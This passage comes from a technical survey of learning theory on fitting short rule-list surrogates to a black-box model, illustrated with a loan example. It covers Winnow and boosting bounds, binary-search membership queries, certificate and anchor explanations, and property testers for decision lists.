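A block of two rules that test A and then B can be written as a weighted sum of products of attributes. The sum is −1 when A is present, +1 when only B is present, and 0 when neither is, so that the later rules determine the output. A longer block of h rules can be written in the same way with products of up to h attributes. The learner does not need to know the blocks in advance, because it gives Winnow every such product as an extra attribute.

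The full list becomes a weighted sum of blocks, with weights that double once per block instead of once per rule. For 20 rules in five blocks of four, Klivans and Servedio's formula gives a total weight of at most 2,048, compared with 17,710 for single attributes. The mistake bound is then about 120 million instead of 2.2 billion, again with the constant set to 1. However, Winnow needs a weight for every product of up to four attributes, and 1,000 attributes have about 42 billion such products.

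The full construction also shortens the products. It approximates each block of h rules using Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 over a fixed interval and rise steeply outside it. The products then need only about √h attributes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The block weights triple instead of doubling, which leaves room for the approximation error. Larger blocks mean fewer triplings but longer products. With about k^(2/3) rules per block, the number of blocks and the length of the products are both about k^(1/3). This gives the bounds in the table, the first in which neither the number of examples nor the running time grows exponentially in k.

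Beigel proved a limit on this approach in 1994. For the alternating list, polynomials built from products of up to d attributes need a total weight of at least 2^Ω(k/d²). Klivans and Servedio match this bound for d up to about k^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. For longer products, Servedio, Tan and Thaler improved both the upper and lower bounds in *Attribute-Efficient Learning and Weight-Degree Tradeoffs for Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2012). Their algorithm has a mistake bound of 2^O(√(k/d)) log n, and they proved that ordinary polynomials need weight at least 2^Ω(√(k/d)). The two results don't match exactly, because the algorithm uses a slightly more general kind of polynomial than the lower bound covers.

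Klivans and Servedio had left open whether a learner running in time n^√k could use only poly(k, log n) examples. The lower bound makes it unlikely that Winnow with ordinary polynomials can do this, because products of up to √k attributes still require a weight of 2^Ω(k^(1/4)), which grows faster than any polynomial in k. The bound doesn't rule out another algorithm. For the 2012 algorithm to have a mistake bound polynomial in k and log n, d has to be about k/(log k)², and its running time of n^d is then not much better than that of exhaustive search.

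### Easier data and easier lists

All these bounds hold for any distribution of inputs, even very unfavourable ones. On uniform inputs, Rivest's simple algorithm is enough to solve the running example. While the remaining part of the list can still give both outputs, each output accounts for at least 1 in 32 of all inputs, or about 28 of the 904 samples. An irrelevant attribute would qualify for a rule only if it had the same value in every remaining sample with one of the outputs. Across all attributes and all five steps, the chance of this is below 2%. Otherwise the algorithm picks only relevant attributes and returns at most five rules, provided it stops once all the remaining outputs agree.

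Long and Servedio prove a more general result in *Attribute-efficient learning of decision lists and linear threshold functions under unconcentrated distributions*. They require only that the distribution of the relevant attributes is not too concentrated, which they measure by comparing the squared probabilities of the attributes' patterns with those under the uniform distribution. The number of samples then grows polynomially with log n, 1/ε and the degree of concentration, and the running time is polynomial in n. The length of the list has no separate effect because later rules decide few inputs. When inputs are uniform, for example, the first five rules of a hundred-rule list decide 31 of every 32 inputs.

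Long and Servedio's algorithm uses boosting. It repeatedly reweights the samples and picks the single attribute that best predicts the outputs under the new weights, then combines the picks in a weighted vote. Ordinary boosting can put most of the weight on a few difficult samples. Their "smooth" version limits this, so the weight stays spread across many samples and some single attribute always remains informative.

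They also tested several boosting algorithms on uniform inputs labelled by random lists with ten relevant attributes. With 1,000 attributes, the smooth algorithm MadaBoost had an average error of 7.2% after 200 samples, 3.9% after 500 and 2.6% after 1,000, compared with 7.9%, 4.5% and 3.3% for ordinary AdaBoost. MadaBoost's error rose less with ten times as many attributes than with a tenth of the samples. With 1,000 samples, going from 100 to 1,000 attributes raised it from 1.4% to 2.6%. Keeping 1,000 attributes but cutting the samples to 100 raised it from 2.6% to 11.9%.

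Real attributes often depend on one another, so an irrelevant one, such as an income threshold close to the one the model uses, can have the same value as a relevant one on almost every sample. Substituting it barely lowers fidelity on the same distribution, but it can mislead someone who reads the list to find out what the model uses.

Lists are also easier to learn when their outputs rarely switch between yes and no. The order of consecutive rules with the same output doesn't matter, so they can share a weight. For a list with ten rules that output no, then ten that output yes, and a default of no, the weights −10 and +1 are enough, again with −0.5 for the default. This reduces W from 17,710 to 110. Valiant, and later Nevo and El-Yaniv, analysed Winnow for lists with few switches, but Klivans and Servedio point out that these results don't improve on the standard analysis when the number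 of switches can be as large as k.

In the easiest case, every rule outputs yes and the default is no. Some rule in a five-rule list must then cover at least a fifth of the yes samples not yet covered. A greedy learner that always picks the yes-rule with the largest coverage therefore covers at least a fifth of the remaining yes samples with each pick, and 40 picks are enough for a sample of about 6,700. The counting bound for 40-rule lists also requires about 6,700 samples, so the guarantee of 95% fidelity holds. This algorithm is fast and needs few samples, but it may return 40 rules when five would be enough.

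### Evidence that the general problem is hard

*Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (Servedio, 1998) uses cryptography to construct rule lists that can be learned from few examples only with unlimited computing power. Each list has its own secret key. The early rules output "no" unless the input contains an encrypted copy of the key, and the outputs of the later rules spell out an encoded version of the key. A single example with output "yes" therefore contains the encrypted key. A learner with unlimited computing power can decrypt it and work out the whole list, but a fast learner can't, so it has to discover the later rules' outputs from examples that each reveal at most one.

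With ε = 0.05, the learner with unlimited computing time needs at most 400 examples, whatever the number of attributes. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe, any polynomial-time learner needs a number of examples that grows almost in proportion to n. Each rule tests only one attribute, but the lists have about n rules, so an attribute-efficient learner would be allowed more than n examples anyway. The result therefore doesn't answer Blum's question.

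Servedio also constructed a class of wider lists that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn attribute-efficiently if a less standard cryptographic assumption holds. In this result, the allowed number of examples depends on the length of the secret key, which is much shorter than the list. He noted that a hardness result based on the length of the list would be more informative.

Another approach gives the learner only approximate statistics about the examples, such as how often the output is yes when attribute A is present. Theorists call a request for such a statistic a statistical query, though it is not a run of the model. The number of statistical queries needed for attribute-efficient learning depends on a known combinatorial quantity, whose value for rule lists was left as an open problem. A high value would rule out a large family of algorithms, but not all algorithms.

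Recent progress has come from stronger assumptions about the data. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces that depend on only s of d attributes. It uses O(s² log⁵ d) samples, apart from factors for ε and δ, even if an adversary replaces a small constant fraction of them. Rule lists of width 1 are halfspaces, but the theorem assumes that the inputs come from a few smooth clusters and that no input lies close to the boundary between yes and no. Yes/no attributes don't form such clusters, and the exponential weights of a long list can put some inputs very close to the boundary. The result therefore doesn't solve Blum's problem, which allows any distribution. For the running example, the bound is also large, at about 14 million samples with the constant set to 1.

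### Getting a list that people can read

For a surrogate of about five rules, running the model 904 times is usually feasible. The main obstacle is the computing time needed to find five useful attributes among 1,000. Winnow and boosting are fast, but they return a weighted sum of possibly hundreds of attributes. That sum may predict the model's outputs well, but people can't read it as a rule list.

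An analyst can still use the weights to narrow the search. Keeping the 30 attributes with the largest weights leaves 142,506 sets of five. At the earlier rate of a million sets per second, Rivest's algorithm could check them all in less than a second. No general theorem ensures that the right attributes are among those 30. But if the search finds a five-rule list that matches all 904 samples, the 95% fidelity guarantee still applies, no matter how the learner found the list. If the search fails, the analyst can't tell whether the filter dropped a relevant attribute or no five-rule list fits. A learner that chooses its own queries can avoid much of this guesswork.

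## Choosing which inputs to query

A learner that chooses its own inputs can test attributes directly, without searching through sets of candidates. An attribute is relevant if changing it alone changes the model's output on at least one input. Isolating one relevant attribute among 1,000 takes about ten queries.

### Binary search between two inputs

The search starts with two inputs that get different outputs. Suppose the loan model approves applicant P and refuses applicant Q, and the two differ in eight attributes. The learner queries a hybrid with P's values for four of the eight and Q's values for the other four. If the model approves the hybrid, the new pair is the hybrid and Q. If the model refuses it, the new pair is P and the hybrid. Either way, the new pair gets different outputs and differs in only four attributes. A second query leaves a pair that differs in two attributes, and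 a third leaves a pair that differs in one. That attribute is relevant because changing it alone changes the output.

Each query halves the number of differences, so ten queries are enough even if the first two inputs differ in all 1,000 attributes. Feldman (2007), in *Attribute-Efficient and Non-adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions*, notes that the 1990s algorithms for identifying relevant attributes all rely on this search.

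P and Q may differ in several relevant attributes, but the search finds only one of them, and the order in which the learner swaps the values determines which one. A new search from another pair can find the same attribute again, so the learner needs a way to look only for new ones.

### The baseline procedure

One way to choose queries is to compare each random input with a copy that keeps only the attributes already found. For the running example, this works as follows.

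1. Pick any input as the baseline, and start with an empty set R of found attributes.
2. Draw a random input x. Make a copy of x in which every attribute outside R has its baseline value. Compare the model's outputs on x and on the copy.
3. If the outputs differ, run a binary search between x and the copy. The two agree on everything in R, so the search finds a new relevant attribute. Add it to R and go back to step 2.
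4. Stop when R contains five attributes, or when the outputs have agreed 90 times in a row since the last addition to R.
5. Run the model on every pattern of the attributes in R, with all other attributes at their baseline values. Apply Rivest's algorithm to the answers, using only the attributes in R.

Suppose the model is the loan list from the beginning and the baseline is an applicant with none of the attributes, whom the model refuses. R starts empty, so every copy is the baseline, and the first approved applicant triggers a search. Suppose this search finds home ownership. The model approves a copy with only this attribute, so the next homeowner with an unpaid default triggers a second search, which finds the unpaid default if no other difference between applicant and copy matters. With these two attributes, step 5 would return the list "if unpaid default, no; else if owns a home, yes;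 otherwise no". This list already has a fidelity of 96.9% on uniform inputs.

### Why the result has 95% fidelity

Let f_R be the model with every attribute outside R held at its baseline value. In the exact-fit case, f_R is also a rule list with at most five rules, because a rule that tests an attribute outside R now either never applies or always applies. We can remove a rule that never applies, and a rule that always applies becomes the default, so we can remove everything below it. Step 5 runs the model on every pattern of R, so Rivest's algorithm returns a list identical to f_R. We still have to show that f_R is close to f.

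If f_R disagrees with the model on more than 5% of inputs, the probability that they agree on all 90 random inputs is below 0.95^90, or about 1%. The learner can stop too early in this way in five cases, when R has zero to four attributes, so the total probability of stopping too early is below 5%. When R has five attributes, the learner can't make this mistake, because a five-rule list has at most five relevant attributes and f_R is then the model itself.

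The argument works for any distribution of inputs and any baseline. It also implies that if the learner keeps searching and finds a sixth relevant attribute, no list of five one-attribute rules matches the model on every input, although one may still come close.

### What it saves

The copies in step 2 depend only on the attributes in R, so there are at most 32 different copies in the whole run. The learner can store the model's outputs on them and reuse them in step 5.

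| Queries | At most |
|---|---|
| Random inputs, five rounds of 90 | 450 |
| Binary searches, five of ten queries | 50 |
| Patterns of the found attributes | 32 |
| Total | 532 |

Random labelling needs 904 samples for the same guarantee. The maximum of 532 queries assumes that every round uses all 90 inputs, but most runs are much shorter. The average for the loan list on uniform inputs is roughly 150 queries. The gap widens as n grows. With a million attributes, the maximum would rise by only 50 queries, while random labelling would need 1,594 samples.

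For five rules, choosing the inputs saves queries and, to a greater extent, computing time. Excluding the time spent running the model, the procedure takes a fraction of a second, whereas an exhaustive search through sets of five attributes could take one processor 95 days.

For longer lists, choosing the inputs may save only computing time. Twenty attributes have about a million patterns, so step 5 is no longer practical, and the learner has to fit the list to random inputs instead. If the learner allows half of ε and δ for missing attributes and half for the fit, the counting bound gives about 3,700 queries for the fit alone, compared with about 3,400 samples for random labelling with all 1,000 attributes. But with random labelling, the learner would have to find a 20-rule list that matches the samples, and there are more than 10^41 sets of 20 attributes. After the binary searches, Rivest's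 algorithm has only 20 attributes to consider and finishes quickly.

With this change to step 5, the number of queries is polynomial in k, log n and 1/ε, and the running time is polynomial in n. Rule lists are therefore attribute-efficiently learnable under any distribution when the learner can choose its queries. Whether this is possible from random examples alone remains an open problem.

### Earlier versions and related results

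The two stages go back to *Learning in the Presence of Finitely or Infinitely Many Irrelevant Attributes* (Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone, 1991). As Feldman describes their approach, the learner first identifies all the relevant attributes and then runs a simple algorithm on those alone. This algorithm doesn't need to be attribute-efficient, because few attributes are left.

Blum and his co-authors used chosen queries to learn parities, functions that depend on whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. Parities show how much chosen queries can help. Feldman proved that learning them attribute-efficiently from uniform random examples is equivalent to decoding certain random error-correcting codes, which researchers widely believe to be intractable. Servedio makes the comparison for arbitrary functions of k of the n attributes, again on uniform inputs. The fastest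 known algorithms that use only random examples take time n^Θ(k), while chosen queries reduce this to a polynomial in n and 2^k.

Bshouty and Hellerstein (1996), in *Attribute-Efficient Learning in Query and Mistake-Bound Models*, generalized the approach in a theorem about classes of functions that are closed under projection and embedding, which roughly means that fixing some attributes or adding irrelevant ones keeps a function in the class. If such a class can be learned in polynomial time from chosen queries, it can also be learned from them attribute-efficiently, provided the learner knows how many attributes are relevant. The theorem doesn't cover rule lists because identifying one exactly can take 2^k queries, as the earlier example of a hidden pattern showed. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, give the same minimum for a single "and"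 condition on k attributes. The baseline procedure avoids this minimum by also using random inputs and accepting 95% fidelity.

Binary search has to make its queries one at a time, because each depends on the previous answer. If a learner can fix all its queries in advance, the model can process them in parallel. Feldman credits Damaschke with the first explicit study of learning with fixed queries, in 1998. Damaschke proved that fixed queries can identify any function of r attributes, and that the number needed is polynomial in r log n + 2^r. Feldman's algorithm learns any "or" of s "and" conditions on uniform inputs with Õ(s⁴ log² n/ε) fixed queries. For five conditions in the running example, that is about 1.2 million queries with the hidden factors set to 1. Fixed queries also let an auditor send the same inputs to several versions of a model, though each version still has to run on all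 of them.

Much of the work on exact learning concerns decision trees. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) gives an algorithm that learns a tree of depth d over n attributes with Õ(2^(2d)) + 2^d log n queries. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of 2^d log n. Theirs randomly divides the attributes into groups and gives all attributes in a group the same value, so each group behaves like a single attribute. For a function with five relevant attributes, their formula gives 200 groups, and all five attributes land in different groups with probability about 95%. The algorithm then learns the function over the groups and finds the relevant attribute in each group that affects the output.

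At depth 5, their bound is about 1,300 queries with the hidden factors set to 1. The baseline procedure needs fewer because it doesn't aim for exact equivalence and because a five-rule list has at most five relevant attributes, while a tree of depth 5 can have 31. A later paper, *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2021), combines queries with random examples from an unknown distribution, as the baseline procedure does. It gives a general method for converting algorithms that learn functions of k attributes into ones whose query count grows linearly with log n.

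For wider rules, the best-studied case is a list in which every rule outputs yes, the default is no, and a rule may test any number of attributes. Learning theorists call such a list of k rules a k-term DNF. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns it in time poly(n) · 2^Õ(√k). This was the first improvement since 1992, when Blum and Rudich reached a time polynomial in n and 2^k. The algorithm needs equivalence queries as well as membership queries, but a surrogate learner can replace the equivalence queries with Angluin's random tests. The improvement matters more for long lists than for short ones, since 2^k is only 32 for five rules. The algorithm doesn't cover lists that mix yes and no rules.

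*DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for the smaller task of recovering one of the rules when the input distribution is arbitrary and unknown. The algorithm produces a list of candidate rules in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

### One rule for one output

An analyst often wants to know only why the model rejected a particular applicant. A single rule can explain that decision, and such a rule may exist even when no short rule list describes the whole model.

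Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed such rules in 2018 under the name "anchors". An anchor for an input x* is a set S of its attributes whose values nearly determine the model's output. If an input y drawn from the input distribution matches x* on S, the model gives y a different output from x* with probability at most ε. If every possible input that matches x* on S gets the same output as x*, complexity theorists call S a certificate.

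In the loan list, "unpaid default" is a certificate for any refusal under rule 1. A homeowner's approval has a certificate of size two, "no unpaid default and owns a home". If 2% of homeowners have an unpaid default, "owns a home" alone is an anchor with an error of 2%. The applicant from the first example, a renter whom the model approves under rule 5, needs a certificate of size four. It includes everything except home ownership, because owning a home would also have led to approval.

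Ribeiro and colleagues find anchors with a greedy search, and their user studies suggest that people understand the results well. But the search has no guarantee on the size of the rule it returns. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that for some models with an average certificate size of two, the search returns a rule containing a constant fraction of all the attributes.

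Their alternative uses a surrogate decision tree that may be far too large to build, but explaining one input requires only the path it takes through the tree. At each step, the algorithm picks the attribute that, once fixed, most reduces the chance that small random changes to the input will alter the output. The number of queries is polynomial in n, the average certificate size, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the share of inputs on which the method may fail. The size of the rule doesn't depend on n. These guarantees hold for uniform inputs, which real data rarely resemble.

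Exact certificates are harder to find. For an arbitrary model, even checking one can require running the model on exponentially many inputs, so most positive results assume that the model is monotone, meaning that adding an attribute never changes a yes to a no. The loan list becomes monotone if the analyst replaces three attributes with their opposites, such as "no unpaid default". Every list of one-attribute rules can be made monotone this way, but the analyst has to know which attributes to reverse.

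For a monotone model, Angluin's method starts with all the attributes present in an approved applicant, removes them one at a time, and puts back any whose removal changes the output to no. This takes up to n queries. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Query Complexity of Certification* that every method that changes one attribute at a time needs a number of queries proportional to n, even when a single attribute explains the output. Their algorithm changes many attributes at once and uses O(k⁸ log n) queries, where k is the largest certificate size that any input requires.

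In *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, Gupta and Manoj (2022) reduced this to at most k(log n + 1) with repeated binary search. Their algorithm puts the approved applicant's attributes in a fixed order and finds the shortest initial stretch that is enough for a yes. The last attribute in that stretch is necessary, so the algorithm keeps it, discards everything after it, and repeats the search on the attributes before it. Each search adds one attribute to the certificate. For the renter in the loan example, four searches are enough.

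The table gives each bound for n = 1,000 and k = 5, with hidden constants set to 1.

| Type of model | Bound | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, one attribute at a time | n | 1,000 |
| Monotone, first algorithm of 2022 | O(k⁸ log n) | 3.9 million |
| Monotone, optimal algorithm | k(log n + 1) | 55 |
| Monotone, lower bound | Ω(k log n) | 50 |
| Arbitrary, known algorithm | O(2^k · k log n) | 1,600 |
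| Arbitrary, lower bound | Ω(2^k + k log n) | 82 |

The O(k⁸ log n) algorithm improves on Angluin's only when n is in the millions or k is smaller. Gupta and Manoj's algorithm is better at any realistic size. It guarantees a certificate no larger than k, where k is the worst case over all inputs. But finding the shortest certificate for one particular input can take half as many queries as there are sets of that size, which is about 4 trillion for sets of five.

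The lower bound for arbitrary models also applies to short rule lists, because the hidden-pattern model that Blanc and colleagues (2022) use to prove the 2^k part is itself a rule list. Naming one attribute that breaks the pattern is enough to explain a refusal, but the learner can't identify which attributes belong to the pattern until a query happens to match it. Monotone models don't require this search because the value of each attribute that favours a yes is known.

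### Inputs that resemble no real data

All these methods run the model on inputs that may be impossible in practice. A hybrid of two applicants may have an income above 50,000 but not above 40,000, or be 19 years old with a 20-year-old bank account. The model still returns an output, but its training data did not determine what that output should be.

This does no harm if the model is a rule list on every possible input, as the exact-fit case assumes. But a real model may behave like a short rule list on real applicants and quite differently on other inputs. Suppose no real applicant's output depends on the 40,000 threshold, but the model's output on the impossible applicant above does. A binary search may then report the threshold as relevant. It is relevant by the definition, but a reader of the surrogate will conclude that the lender takes the threshold into account.

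The fidelity check is more reliable than the list of attributes. Step 2 always compares the model's output on the copy with its output on a real input. If the two agree often enough, f_R has high fidelity on real inputs, even if the model behaves oddly on the copies. However, f_R may then depend on many attributes and may not be a short list.

A learner can avoid some impossible inputs by swapping whole fields. With 50 numeric fields of 20 thresholds each, finding the field that changes the output takes six queries. At most five more narrow its value until the two inputs lie on either side of a single threshold. This takes 11 queries instead of ten, and every query contains an income that someone could have. Combinations across fields can still be impossible, such as the 19-year-old with the old account.

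It also helps to start from two real applicants who are similar but get different outputs. If they differ in 30 attributes, the search takes five queries, and every hybrid differs from one of them in at most 15 attributes.

### Local queries and their limits

*Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) defines a query as r-local if it differs from some randomly drawn example in at most r attributes. The motivation was a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum, in which a learning algorithm generated images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images looked meaningless, so the labels were unreliable. A trained model gives a definite answer where a person would hesitate, which makes unreliable labels harder to notice.

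Awasthi and colleagues proved that order log n changes are enough to learn decision trees of depth O(log n) in polynomial time if the input distribution is "locally smooth", meaning that changing one attribute never changes an input's probability by more than a constant factor α. Real attributes often violate this condition. If 2% of applicants have an unpaid default, α must be at least 49. When attributes are income thresholds, changing one can produce an impossible input, which has probability zero, so no α is large enough.

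Staying close to real inputs also takes more queries. Suppose only one of 1,000 attributes matters for a given applicant. A binary search that can change any number of attributes at once finds it in ten queries. A learner that can change at most ten at a time may have to try 100 groups before the output changes, and then needs up to four more queries to find the attribute within the group.

For arbitrary distributions, local queries may not help at all. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) proves this by copying attributes. Suppose the data has ten attributes, each recorded in 100 columns that always agree in real inputs. The model applies some rule when all the copies agree and outputs yes otherwise. Changing fewer than 100 columns of a real input always creates a disagreement, so the model always outputs yes, which reveals nothing about the rule.

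With this construction, the paper shows that even n^0.99 changes don't make decision lists learnable in polynomial time unless they are already learnable without queries. Rivest's algorithm already learns lists of one-attribute rules in polynomial time, so the result matters only for rules that test more than one attribute. The result also concerns only running time and leaves open whether local queries can reduce the number of runs. A second construction, for decision trees, takes a majority vote among the copies, so changing a few of them has no effect. Real data can come close to this when several fields record nearly the same fact.

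The same paper shows that changing one attribute at a time is enough to learn yes-rules of any width with a default of no, if each rule has "evident" examples. These are inputs that satisfy only that rule and that no single change can make satisfy another rule instead. Starting from such an input, the learner changes each attribute in turn, and the ones that turn the output to no are exactly those the rule tests. This takes 1,000 queries per input in the running example. The learner can't tell in advance which inputs are evident, so it derives a candidate rule from every approved applicant and then discards the candidates that a second random sample contradicts.

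## Checking whether the model is close to a rule list

The counts of 904 samples and 532 queries both assume that some five-rule list fits the model exactly. A property tester, which is a randomized algorithm, can check this kind of assumption. It accepts with probability at least 2/3 if the model is a rule list, and rejects with probability at least 2/3 if the model disagrees with every rule list on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs raises both probabilities as close to 1 as the analyst wants.

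Testing whether a model is close to a rule list can take fewer queries than learning the list, because a tester only has to answer yes or no. Testing never needs many more queries than learning, because an analyst can always fit a list and then compare it with the model on fresh random inputs.

The baseline procedure becomes a tester with one change. After finding the fifth attribute, it compares the model with the copies on up to 90 more random inputs. It rejects if any outputs differ, because the model then depends on a sixth attribute. It also rejects if no list fits the answers in step 5. In the running example, this takes at most 622 queries. The procedure always accepts a five-rule list. It rejects a model that is more than 5% away from every such list with probability at least 94%, under any distribution of inputs. A specialized tester is therefore useful only if it needs fewer queries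 or covers other lists, such as those of any length.

### A tester for uniform inputs

*Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (Bshouty, 2019) gives a tester for rule lists of any length. It makes Õ(1/ε) queries on uniform inputs, regardless of the number of attributes. Later rules decide few uniform inputs, so every list is close to one with about log(1/ε) rules. In outline, the tester works as follows, where k is a limit on the number of attributes that matter.

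1. Divide the attributes at random into k³ blocks. For k = 5 and n = 1,000, this gives 125 blocks of about eight attributes.
2. Draw two random inputs, u and v. Build a hybrid with u's values in the blocks found so far and v's values everywhere else. Run the model on u and on the hybrid.
3. If the outputs differ, run a binary search between the two, swapping whole blocks, to find a new block that affects the output. Reject if more than k blocks turn up.
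4. After enough agreements in a row, stop and fix all attributes outside the found blocks at random values.
5. Check that each found block behaves like a single attribute. Then learn a short list that treats each block as one attribute, and compare it with the model on fresh random inputs. Accept if they agree closely.

A long list passes step 3 because its later rules rarely affect the search. Any given rule's condition holds in both u and v with probability 1/4. When it does, it also holds in every hybrid of the two, so no later rule can affect the search. The chance that none of the first 20 rules applies to both inputs is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

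The number of attributes does not affect the query count because the binary search stops at a block. Finding one of 125 blocks takes seven queries, whether a block has eight attributes or 8,000, and the tester never identifies which of them matters. At realistic sizes this saves little, since finding the exact attributes takes only 50 of the baseline procedure's 622 queries. Bshouty's constants add far more queries than this saves. With k = 5, a failure probability of 1/3 and the remaining constant as small as the theorem allows, step 4 requires about 980 agreements in a row, or 1,960 queries.

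### Lists of a limited length

Under other distributions, a model can be a list of 200 rules and still be far from every list of five rules, so an analyst who wants a short surrogate needs a tester that limits the list's length. Bshouty's tester for lists of length k makes Õ(k²/ε) queries under any distribution. In the running example, that is 500 queries if the factors hidden by the Õ are set to 1.

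This tester has to evaluate candidate lists on real inputs, but it has identified only which blocks matter, not which attribute in each block is relevant. To find that attribute's value in a given input, it splits the block into the attributes that are present and those that are absent, and checks which part affects the output. Doing this for every block takes about k queries per input, and the tester needs about k/ε inputs.

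*Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) reduces the number of queries this step needs on uniform inputs. The tester draws about log(1/ε) random inputs and combines them, so that an attribute is present in a combination if it is present in an odd number of the inputs combined. Five inputs give 31 combinations. Once the tester knows the relevant values in the five original inputs, it can calculate them for all 31 combinations without further queries. Testing the broader question of whether a model depends on at most k attributes takes O(k2^k + 1/ε) queries in total, or 180 in the running example with the constant set to 1. Every tester needs on the order of 1/ε queries, because with fewer it would usually miss a disagreement on an ε share of inputs.

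### Why the distribution matters so much

Testing for lists of any length is much harder when the distribution is arbitrary. Chen, Fei and Patel (2024), in *Distribution-Free Testing of Decision Lists with a Sublinear Number of Queries*, give a tester that uses Õ(n^(11/12)/ε³) queries. They also prove that every tester needs at least on the order of √n queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that a tester limited to random samples needs at least on the order of n samples.

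Checking is difficult because a set of outputs can rule out every rule list even when no smaller part of the set does. Suppose a model outputs yes for an applicant with attributes A and C, no for B and C, yes for B and D, and no for A and D. No rule list fits all four applicants, because each attribute, whether present or absent, occurs with both outputs and so can't be the condition of the first rule. Yet for any three of the applicants, there is a list that fits. For example, "if A, yes; else if C, no; otherwise yes" fits the first three.

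The same example extends to 1,000 attributes divided into 250 groups of four like this one. The groups are ranked, and the highest-ranked group with an attribute present decides the output. Each real input contains just one of these pairs, and all pairs are equally likely. Every rule list is wrong on at least a quarter of real inputs, but the tester can prove a contradiction only after it has found all four members of a group. Two random inputs reveal all four if they are opposite pairs from the same group, such as A with C and B with D. As in the birthday paradox, the tester needs only about 38 random inputs for an even chance of drawing such a match, or about 1,180 with a million attributes.

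Queries on other pairs of attributes rarely find the missing members, because nearly all attributes belong to other groups. In this simplified example, an input with many attributes could expose the top-ranked group quickly. Chen, Fei and Patel's proof for rule lists includes extra steps to handle such queries. The difficulty disappears on uniform inputs, because each contains about 500 attributes and the top-ranked group decides 15 of every 16 inputs.

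Even after drawing a match, the tester doesn't know which two inputs form it, and checking every pair would take on the order of n queries. Chen, Fei and Patel first solve the simpler problem of testing whether a set of pairwise comparisons forms a consistent ranking. Their tester sorts about √n randomly chosen items, uses binary search to place other sampled items between them, and then compares only items in the same interval. This reduces the number of queries to about √n. Rule lists are harder because a yes on an input with many attributes shows only that some yes-rule outranks every no-rule that applies, without identifying that yes-rule.

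The table gives the bounds for one-attribute rules, with n = 1,000, k = 5, ε = 0.05 and hidden factors set to 1. Those factors can be large. For example, step 4 of the uniform tester takes 1,960 queries.

| Inputs | Lists | Bound | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any length | Õ(1/ε) | 20 |
| Arbitrary | Length at most k | Õ(k²/ε) | 500 |
| Arbitrary | Any length, known tester | Õ(n^(11/12)/ε³) | 4.5 million |
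| Arbitrary | Any length, lower bound | Order √n | 32 |
| Arbitrary, random samples only | Any length, lower bound | Order n | 1,000 |

For comparison, the counting bound for fitting a list of any length was about 146,000 labelled samples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the known tester needs fewer queries than fitting only when n^(1/12) exceeds 1/ε², or 400, which requires more than 10^31 attributes. The result matters mainly for theory, because it shows that testing rule lists under arbitrary distributions takes asymptotically fewer queries than testing halfspaces, which takes on the order of n.

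### Testers that may abstain

The uniform tester's guarantee covers only uniform inputs, so an analyst can't safely use it on real data. Checking uniformity first is infeasible because it takes a number of samples exponential in n. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) lets the tester abstain instead. With high probability, the tester must not reject a true rule list or accept a model that is ε-far from every list on the real inputs. If the inputs are uniform, it must also give an answer.

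Their tester runs the same procedure on real inputs and on uniform ones. The procedure fits a list using a method designed for uniform inputs, then compares the list with the model on fresh inputs. If the acceptance rates on the two kinds of input are nearly equal, the tester reports the majority answer. Otherwise, it abstains. A model that is a rule list passes on uniform inputs, so if it fails on real ones, the tester abstains rather than rejecting it. A model that is far from every list on real inputs fails there, so the tester doesn't accept it.

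Suppose the model is a list of 12 rules, and rule 8 decides 30% of real applicants because few of them meet the earlier conditions. On uniform inputs, rule 8 decides only one input in 256, so the fitted list may leave it out. A fitted list without rule 8 passes on uniform inputs but fails on real applicants, and the tester abstains.

The method takes Õ(1/ε) queries, while a tester that must always answer needs at least order √n. When the method does answer, the analyst doesn't have to rely on an unverified assumption. But real attributes are rarely uniform, so the tester may abstain on every dataset the analyst cares about. The constants are also large. The published version abstains when the acceptance rates differ by more than one percentage point, and measuring the difference that precisely can take tens of thousands of repetitions. The proof would also work with a threshold of 15 points,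 which needs only a few hundred.

### Models that rarely say yes

If a model approves 1% of inputs, the list "always no" has 99% fidelity. An ordinary tester with ε = 0.05 can then accept the model, whichever inputs it approves. *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) instead uses relative error, which is the number of disagreements divided by the number of inputs the model approves. For this model, a list that misses half of the approvals and makes no other mistakes has a relative error of 50%, although its fidelity is 99.5%.

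The tester makes Õ(1/ε) queries, close to the lower bound of order 1/ε. A list that rarely outputs yes must begin with many rules that output no, and an input that gets a yes must fail the conditions of all those rules. The tester samples inputs that get a yes, finds the attributes that have the same value in all of them, and fixes those values. If the model is a rule list, this should leave a list that outputs yes fairly often, which an ordinary tester can check. Further checks detect models that only appear to have this structure.

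The count assumes a supply of inputs drawn uniformly at random from all those the model approves. An analyst without this supply has to run the model on random inputs, which takes about 100 runs per approval if the model approves 1% of them. An archive of approved applications won't work, because real applicants are not a uniform sample.

### Models that are almost rule lists

Suppose ε is 5% and the best rule list disagrees with a model on 3% of inputs. The model is neither a rule list nor ε-far from one, so a correct tester may accept or reject it. Trained models that resemble rule lists are usually in this range, because nothing in their training forces an exact match.

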